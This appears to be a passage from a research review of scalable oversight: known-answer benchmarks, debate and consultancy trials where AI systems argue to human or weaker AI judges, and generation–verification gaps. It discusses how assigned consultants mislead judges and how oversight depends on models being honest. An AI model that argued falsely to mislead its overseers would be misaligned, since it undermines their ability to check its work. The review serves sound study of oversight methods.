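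*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) has the most reliable answers because the researchers ran the experiments themselves. Its 2,653 records cover changes to how language models are trained or run, such as a new learning-rate schedule. Producing the records took 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 65 hours per record. They include changes that made performance worse, which published papers often leave out.

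A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, read about each untested change and predicted its effect. The researchers compared the predicted ranking with the real one using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across five research settings, the average correlation was 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate test on five pretraining setups, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model chose three of 16 changes to try, records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best one by an average of 58%.

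In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest model with past records (0.64) did better than the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less, raising Claude Opus 5's correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. At least for this kind of research, a judge's access to past results seems to matter more than its general ability. An oversight experiment should therefore give assisted and unassisted judges the same records. Otherwise the assistant may get credit for information that the judges could have used without it.

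By October 2026, untrained models could predict the effects of small, well-defined changes to model training fairly well, so the claim that they can only guess at research results is out of date. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for research ideas in general.

### First Proof and the price of expert checking

Checking a mathematical proof requires no new data, but it does require an expert reader unless someone translates the proof into a language such as Lean. First Proof is a non-profit project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Its first round had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician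 Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some answers cited a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

The October 2026 round, described in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), relied on experts' time to get better answers. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, and the organisers selected ten after a first round of refereeing. Five AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with no human help. About thirty expert referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

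The referees gave separate grades for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work). Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) explains that in June they had used a single scale from "essentially flawless" to "rejected". Researchers can't tell from a single grade whether a referee who asked for major revisions found a hole in the proof or only disliked the writing. They need to know which it was when they use the grades to score an overseer who was asked only whether the proof is correct.

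The three grades diverged. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers got negative average marks for exposition. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. A system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, solved none.

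Astra's ten answers cost $36. Checking the answers from all five systems took thirty referees two days, or 60 days of expert time for at most 50 solutions. The organisers gave negative marks to discourage wrong answers, which also use up referees' time. A system could therefore score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer, and one system left some problems unanswered.

The grades are still expert judgements. The unpublished human proof shows that the problem has a solution, but an AI system may solve it differently, and the referees have to be able to follow its proof. First Proof therefore depends on capable experts, as sandwiching does.

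### Research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest getting known answers from research that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. A research project involves many fuzzy decisions, such as which experiment to run next and what a surprising result means. People now know how the project turned out, but the model shouldn't have seen the outcome in training.

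Researchers could give an AI agent the notes, code and drafts from partway through a project, and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. They could also ask non-experts to work on already solved problems with help from AI agents, and test which ways of organising and reviewing the work lead to the correct results. Using older models with earlier training cutoffs would make more finished projects available.

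The first risk is leakage. Backtests of forecasts have shown that stated training cutoffs are unreliable, and research results often circulate in talks, preprints and public code before the final paper appears. A test set also becomes unsuitable for new models as their training data catches up with it. Wen and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training data ran to November 2024, five months past their cutoff. Older models avoid this problem, but they are less capable than the systems that overseers most need to judge. Unpublished work is safer, but someone has to spend a hundred hours implementing each idea or persuade mathematicians to hold back their proofs.

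Publication bias would distort the scores even if nothing leaked. Tyner and colleagues estimated from a sample of 200 papers that about 90% of claims had significant results, so an overseer who always predicted success would be right about 90% of the time. Asking which of two ideas did better removes that strategy, but the published answer can still be wrong. If 49 of 100 published positive findings would replicate, an overseer who believes all 100 scores 100% against the published results, while one who accepts only those 49 scores 49%. Scoring against replications instead would reverse the two scores.

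In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score a proposal by how closely it matches the most similar paper published after a cutoff date. They describe the score as a surrogate for quality, and there is some support for this. In 60 comparisons, expert readers preferred the trained model's proposals 25 times, preferred proposals derived from published papers 25 times, and called the other 10 ties. However, the score would be low for a good idea that nobody pursued and high for a mistaken idea that was fashionable.

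Finished projects are also an unrepresentative sample. In SCORE, 1,500 papers were eligible for replication, but teams started only 198 and completed 164. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, the studies that no team took on often required macaques, brain scanners or participants with autism. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed to understand or rethink something, along with comparisons that ended in a tie. First Proof accepts only problems already solved in 12 pages or fewer. These filters are sensible, but they tend to exclude work that is hard to evaluate.

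Abandoned projects are usually missing from the test, so an overseer gets no credit for recognising that a line of research was unproductive. Researchers could reduce this bias by enrolling projects at the start and recording how each one ends, including those that stop early.

The most serious difficulty is that only recent results are unknown to the model, and researchers have had little time to check those. SCORE published its replications between eight and 17 years after the original papers. Researchers can therefore learn what a new project's authors concluded long before anyone knows whether they were right. One way around this would be to have overseers judge new papers now, then pay for replications of a random sample and score the overseers against the results.

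## Whether AI assistance and debate help judges on these tasks

Several research teams have asked people or weaker models to judge questions like these with AI help, then scored the judgements against a source or a later outcome. Most compared debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, reasoning that lying should be harder than refuting a lie.

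### Who sees what in a debate

A debate usually starts with a question and two possible answers. Researchers assign one answer to each of two debaters, often copies of the same model, who argue for a fixed number of rounds, typically three. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater sees the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first's argument before responding. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In some designs, the judge can also ask questions between rounds.

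In consultancy, the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also tested open versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it chooses.

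Sometimes the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't read. The judge may then do better after a debate only because it has learned facts from the text, not because the debate helped it with hard reasoning.

In trials with human judges, each judge usually answers twice, before and after the exchange. Researchers can then compare the two answers to count how many people the exchange corrected and how many it misled.

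### Debates about COVID-19 and new technology

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate and consultancy on 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

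In 448 sessions of each procedure, debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 63.2% to 70.1%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points, from just over 61% to 60.0%. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges about equally. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0, but a test of whether the procedures affected the two groups differently gave a p-value of 0.13, so that contrast could be due to chance.

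The small average change under consultancy conceals two large ones. Rahman and colleagues' session counts imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel because the researchers made the consultant wrong about half the time. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that was right a share c of the time, their accuracy would be

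0.84c + 0.37(1 − c)

which passes debate's 70% once c exceeds about 0.7. A fairly reliable consultant would therefore have beaten debate on average accuracy. But the judges would still have accepted 63% of its false answers, and catching those is the main purpose of oversight.

Judges were overconfident after both procedures. Treating their confidence as a probability of being right gives a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 that judges would have got by always saying 50%. The debate score is slightly better than that, but worse than the 0.21 they would have got by always saying 70%.

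The second large trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants across five conditions and covered ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable.

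Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates in advance, with three turns per side of at most 100 words each. Each participant judged a single debate, without looking anything up, and gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading it. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

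The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final accuracies differed by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with people or AI models. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points after reading, but neither gain was statistically significant. When all three groups are pooled, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

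Combining independent answers worked better than discussion after the debate, which added almost nothing. When Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence gave a final accuracy of 65.3%.

These results are modest, and they come from questions on which the false side was hard to defend. The researchers required each debater to stay consistent with a broad position on the topic, so the false side in the supersonic debate had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. A debater free to choose a subtler falsehood might have misled more people. No outside expert checked the statements, though the researchers drew the true ones from sources such as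 NASA.

Carro and colleagues also tried eight AI models as judges. Without special instructions, the five commercial models got 85–93% of the questions right before reading anything. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and had no statistically significant effect on the other four, though Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

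The paper's title contrasts people and AI judges more sharply than these results support. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true belief about the topic in half the runs and a false one in the rest, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Those gains are similar to the pooled human gain, though the other three commercial models showed no significant change. In the COVID-19 trial, GPT-4o without special instructions was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same as people.

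### Showing people the evidence without the argument

Unlike these two trials, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared debate with simply giving judges the evidence, using the kind of fact-checking that long answers require. People rated the accuracy of single sentences from answers written by Gemini, and the researchers scored these ratings against labels from high-quality human raters. An AI checker with web search correctly rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people averaged 75.1%.

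The checker was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 60.5% right, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted people. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output and compared their accuracy on these sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. A one-turn debate, in which raters saw two versions of the output supporting opposite verdicts, made no significant difference.

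Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict helped them when the checker was right and misled them when it was wrong, so the average barely changed. People shown only the evidence did better than unassisted people when the checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. The best arrangement accepted the checker's confident ratings and sent the remaining sentences, with the evidence, to several people. It reached 91.3% on the full set, against 87.7% for the checker alone.

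The benefit of assistance disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A one- or two-hour experiment may therefore overstate how much an assistant would help an experienced overseer.

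This result isn't strong evidence against debate with a more capable AI, because people already outperformed the checker on the sentences Jain and colleagues used. But it suggests another explanation for the gain in the COVID-19 trial. Debaters in that trial cited reference sources, and judges might have improved just as much by reading those sources without the arguments.

### Forecasting with good and bad assistants

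In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities that would be settled at the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chat assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, one instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

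The score was the distance between a forecast and the outcome, divided by the spread of the control group's errors on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the noisy one (28% lower). The difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups was not statistically significant.

The noisy assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the good one's. When the researchers asked both assistants directly, the noisy one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, while the good one overestimated them by 20%. The noisy assistant's users might have done well because they recognised bad advice and ignored it. They might also have benefited from advice they couldn't judge, because even a poor estimate can show someone roughly how large a number should be, and the control assistant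 gave no estimates.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network in a technical unit, strongly affected this result. Many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin instead. The noisy assistant's users typically gave much higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced average error by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so these figures are weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

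Without the Bitcoin question, there are also signs that the noisy assistant misled its typical user. Measured by each group's median forecast, the error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the noisy one. The noisy assistant therefore seems to have lowered the average error by preventing some very bad guesses, while pulling typical forecasts away from the truth. If people had reliably recognised its advice as bad, their median forecasts should have stayed close to the control group's. The trial can't show this for certain because participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant, and no group worked entirely alone.

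There seems to be no newer trial of people forecasting with an AI assistant, although the assistants have changed a great deal. Schoenegger and colleagues note that GPT-4 did significantly worse than the human crowd's median in an earlier tournament, so their participants were probably not overseeing a more capable forecaster. By November 2026, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* described AI as better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events, a somewhat stronger claim than the parity found in recent tournaments. People today might gain more by following an assistant's advice, but they might also find its errors harder to spot.

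### What happens on fully checkable questions

Experiments with answer keys are much easier to run, and most of them use weaker AI models as judges instead of people. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions, including ones on mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy across the tasks, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters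 less accurate than when they answered alone.

Judges in open consultancy tended to believe the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less likely to believe it when it had chosen the right one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weaker judges on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. After a debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing between the two models at random. Judges who instead read arguments the models had made independently were right 57.0% of the time.

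The best result, 62.1%, came from a collaborative procedure in which the models look for the point their disagreement depends on and may change their answers. The judge contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in the detailed results for one judge, that judge accepted their shared answer almost every time. Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The procedure also depends on the models being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge who trusts it is in much the same position as one who trusts the policy.

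### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate works in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then marked the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it would not have given. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

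Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not raise the score as much as debate did, so the benefit didn't come only from giving the judge more to read.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help:

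1. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

The researchers tested the second condition by reading transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges usually worked through the problem themselves whether or not a critic was present. But a critic can make a judge less careful. In one unsuccessful pair, judges worked through the problem themselves in 67–82% of the transcripts without a critic and only 16–31% of those with one.

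The size of the capability gap did not predict the results. Debate helped judges that solved 8.5, 32 and 50 percentage points fewer problems than the debater, but not those that solved 8.7 and 13.2 points fewer. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, though. Both conditions held in the pairs where debate helped and neither held in the others, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone is enough.

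When debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's verdict would have done about as well. An independent judge could still protect against a critic that lies, but the experiment doesn't measure that protection because these critics were free to give their honest view.

Judges who saw only the opening statements scored about the same as those who saw the whole debate, so later rounds had no measurable effect on scores. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. One independent critique may be enough for judging a single answer. Extra rounds might matter more when debate is used to train models, which is covered later.

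### Why the results do not form a trend

| Study | Judge and capability gap | Source of truth | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People; the AI had reference sources | Expert labels based on journal articles | First answer; consultancy | Debate +6.9 points, consultancy −1.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts; a strong AI model | Published facts chosen by the researchers | First answer; consultancy | Debate +16.3 points, consultancy −2.5 |
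| Jain and colleagues | People; the AI was weaker on these sentences | Labels from high-quality raters | Unassisted people | Evidence +4.0 points, debate no significant change |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | People; no clear AI advantage | Later outcomes | A weaker assistant that gave no forecasts | Error down 24–28% |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI judges as strong as the debaters or weaker | Answer keys | Judge alone; consultancy | Better than consultancy, mixed against judge alone |
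| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI judges | Answer keys | Judge alone; two independent consultants | Debate 49.2%, two consultants 57.0% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI judges | Program tests and puzzle solutions | Consultancy with a freely chosen answer | +7 to +16 points for three pairs, no effect for two |

Debate seems to help more consistently on partially verifiable tasks than on fully checkable ones, but the judges differed as well as the tasks. The main positive results on partially verifiable tasks come from human judges, while the experiments on fully checkable tasks used AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same partially verifiable questions as people, the results were also mixed. The judge's prior knowledge may therefore matter more than whether the answer can be fully checked.

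The kind of capability gap also differs in almost every row. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had documents to cite, while Elasky and colleagues' judges had all the information but were less able to use it. A judge who can't follow an argument needs somebody to break it into steps small enough to check, not just to supply a missing fact, and that is closer to the problem that more capable AI would create.

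The apparent benefit of AI assistance or debate depends on the baseline. Consultancy with an assigned answer is an easy baseline to beat, as the section on scoring overseers explained. The judge's first answer is a fairer comparison, but some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question for longer. Jain and colleagues compared debate with the evidence alone, and Kenton and colleagues compared it with letting the judge read the article. Debate did worse in both comparisons. The results also can't be put on one scale, because they are variously reported as points of accuracy, points of macro-F1 and percentage reductions in forecasting error.

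The two conditions for a useful critic are also harder to meet for forecasts. A judge can check a critic's claim that the forecaster misread a poll, but can't check when the forecast is made whether 70% is a better probability than 60%. Nobody can confirm that the critic is the better forecaster until many questions have resolved.

A cleaner test would vary only the AI's capability while keeping the questions and judges the same. No published study seems to have done this for forecasting or long factual answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the abilities of judges and debaters on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' ability made little difference. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tests whether AI forecasters improve by deliberating with each other, not whether a weaker judge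 can evaluate them.

Two of the human trials came close to testing whether the gap in skill between judge and assistant matters. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the assistants helped more and less skilled forecasters about equally, but they measured skill with only a few quick questions. Jain and colleagues found that the benefit of assistance disappeared as people became better fact-checkers, which suggests that the gap matters, though they didn't set out to vary it.

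In a forecasting version, models of different ability could argue both sides of the same questions, and one group of judges could see only the evidence the models had found. By the earlier calculation, detecting a forecasting error of ten points takes about 660 questions. At the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues report, judging them would take roughly 120 hours for each model in the comparison.

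## How the gaps between producing, judging and criticising depend on checkability

A critic can help a judge only if it recognises flaws and explains them well enough for the judge to confirm them. Recognising and explaining flaws are separate abilities, so a model may rate a summary as poor without being able to name anything wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure, on a single scale, how well a model produces, judges and criticises answers.

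### One scale for three abilities

The model answers each question twice, and researchers calculate three averages:

- G, for generator, is the average quality of all the answers.
- D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the model itself picks the answer it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- C, for critique, is the average quality when critiques decide. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

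Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and that G is 70%, D is 80% and C is 74%. D − G is 10 points, so the model recognises some of its own mistakes, and developers could improve its answers by letting it choose between them. The overseer gains 4 points from the critiques (C − G). To gain the remaining 6 points (D − C), the overseer would have to trust a rating that comes without reasons. If C were below 70%, the critiques would be leading the overseer to worse answers.

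If every question is equally hard and the two answers are independent, exactly one of them is right on 42% of questions. Only then does the choice matter. If g is the share of right answers and k is the chance of picking the right one when only one is right, then

accuracy after choosing = g² + 2g(1 − g)k

Choosing by coin flip has a k of 0.5 and leaves accuracy at 70%, while a perfect chooser raises it to 91%. In this example, the model's own ratings have a k of about 0.74 and achieve 48% of the possible gain, and its critiques have a k of about 0.60 and achieve 19%. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a similar relationship in a simulation where answer quality varied by degrees. A verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality got about half of a perfect verifier's gain, even when choosing among 4,096 answers.

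The formula also shows that D − G can shrink while judgement stays equally good. If G rises to 90% and k stays at 0.74, choosing adds only about 4 points, because fewer mistakes are left to avoid.

### What the first measurements found

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a given topic, and to judge and criticise such summaries. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none.

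Some of those extra flaws might have been spurious, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw that the writer recorded. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%).

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But their judgement improved too, and on summaries judging (D) stayed ahead of criticising (C) by roughly the same amount at every model size.

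The researchers repeated the measurements on synthetic tasks, for which a program provided the right answers. D was again ahead of C on logic puzzles in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. C was ahead of D on adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and answering reading-comprehension questions.

### Why C can be ahead of D

Part of this difference comes from how Saunders and colleagues measured C. When the model acts as a discriminator, nobody corrects its rating, but when it acts as a critic, its critique is checked. On the synthetic tasks, a program with the right answer did the checking. For example, the model can guess that the sixth digit of a sum should be a 4. If the guess is right, the program confirms it and the wrong sum loses; otherwise the program dismisses the guess and it has no effect.

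Suppose a model gets 70% of its sums right but cannot tell which ones are wrong, so its D is also 70%. When it criticises a wrong sum, it happens to name a real error 30% of the time. The program confirms those errors, and a coin flip settles the other cases. That makes k 0.65 and C 76%. Some of C − G therefore comes from the checker. This is a real advantage of having a checker, but it does not show that the model can articulate what it knows.

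Having the model rate its own critiques removes the advantage. Saunders and colleagues suspected that C would then fall below D on the synthetic tasks, but did not test this. They ran a related test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, in which the model wrote several critiques of each summary and scored how helpful they were. They then picked the summary with the highest-scoring critique as the misleading one. This became more accurate as the number of critiques grew, but seemed to level off below the accuracy of the model's direct ratings.

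D can also overstate what the model could explain. A discriminator might learn to associate a certain writing style with flawed summaries without noticing any particular flaw. People's judgements also served as the ground truth for the summaries, though those people missed many flaws. Labellers criticised 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% with assistance.

Another way to evaluate a critique is to test whether it helps a model improve its answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a small model improved a larger model's answers on reasoning and alignment tests, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. Such a test needs a control in which the model revises its answers without a critique, since a second attempt alone can improve them.

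Even when D exceeds C, an overseer may have good reason to work on critiques, because a discriminator learns from labels, and on hard tasks the labels may be wrong. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security flaw that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on people's verdicts would learn to approve code that contains the flaw, but a critic could describe it and let a person confirm it.

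### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Many researchers use the name generation–verification gap for the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A model might fail to name a country's capital but accept the right name when it sees it.
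- A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with factoring a large number.
- An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing or art and making it.

Researchers can measure the first two against known answers, but only facts are easy to trace to particular training data. Aesthetic gaps are hard to trace and have no known answers to measure against. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that they should be especially large, because creative work has to be both good and new. It also notes that the verifier in such fields only approximately judges quality, so using it to choose between outputs raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

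Davidson and colleagues concentrate on facts. Their measure of generation, U_G, is the average chance that the model produces the right answer. To measure verification, they show the model a proposed answer. If it accepts right answers with probability a and rejects wrong ones with probability r, and a share α of the proposed answers are wrong, then

U_V = (1 − α)a + αr

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

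The second formula subtracts the score of a model that always gives the more common verdict. On basketball scores from around 2013, for example, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. When half the proposed scores are wrong, U_V is 0.84, above the 0.5 for guessing. When only a tenth are wrong, U_V is 0.81, below the 0.9 for always accepting. Whether a verifier is useful therefore depends on how often the policy makes mistakes.

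For a model that checks its own answers, the share of wrong answers is 1 − U_G. Davidson and colleagues put that share into the formula for U_V and subtract U_G to get the gap. This measure is flawed when the model is usually wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time and rejects all its answers would get a gap of 0.6, even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

These figures can be converted into Saunders and colleagues' D. If a model judges one right and one wrong score separately, picks the one it accepts, and flips a coin when its verdicts are the same, it picks the right one with probability (a + r)/2, which is 0.84 for the basketball scores. If the model's two attempts were independent, choosing between them would raise its accuracy from 50% to 67%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers made the wrong scores by changing the right ones by up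 to ten points, and a model's own mistakes are likely to seem more plausible to it.

### How training opens and closes the factual gap

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts to control what the models had seen. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models on these sentences, two sizes from each of four families. The models never saw the test questions in training.

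The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. In most cases, the gap closed with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

The researchers also replaced the original answers with new ones and continued training. The models then produced the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is not very surprising, since nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answers had become false. News reports often omit this too. An AI judge in this state would approve a biography that gives someone's former job as their current one.

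The team looked for the same patterns in commercial models, using facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not produce facts with somewhat more coverage, and they did both well on the best-covered facts.

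The models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a particular place in the US singles chart in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten.

The averages across the first three datasets show why the size of a gap needs careful reading:

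| Model | Produced the right answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Uncorrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 points |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 points |

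The uncorrected gap is U_V − U_G, measured when half the proposed answers are wrong. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap, but its verdicts were right only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It also declined to answer many questions that asked it to produce a fact. Smaller models therefore have wider gaps partly because guessing scores 50% on judging but almost nothing on producing.

Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much. The model produced no more right answers. When judging, it accepted more right answers (90%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%).

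### When a model cannot see its own mistakes

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a definition closer to D − G. They had each model answer every question 128 times and score its own answers, then measured how much more accurate the high-scoring answers were than the full set. On mathematics, medium-sized and large models usually showed a gain, but small models did not. As a share of the room for improvement, the gain also grew with the computing power used in pretraining.

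Some of that growth may not reflect better judgement. In the two-answer model above, the gain as a share of the room for improvement is 2g(k − 0.5). With k fixed at 0.74, this share rises from 14% when the model is right 30% of the time to 34% when it is right 70% of the time. A model that solved more problems would therefore seem to verify better even if its judgement had not improved.

Most models in this study did not improve on information retrieval. The researchers found no gap for the Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, according to Davidson and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for their abilities to produce and judge answers to converge. Too little exposure would also leave no gap, so this explanation holds only if the models answered most of the questions correctly. The two groups also got their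 wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, while Song, Zhang and colleagues took them from the model being tested. A model that has learned a false claim may both produce it and judge it correct, in which case choosing among its own answers will not help.

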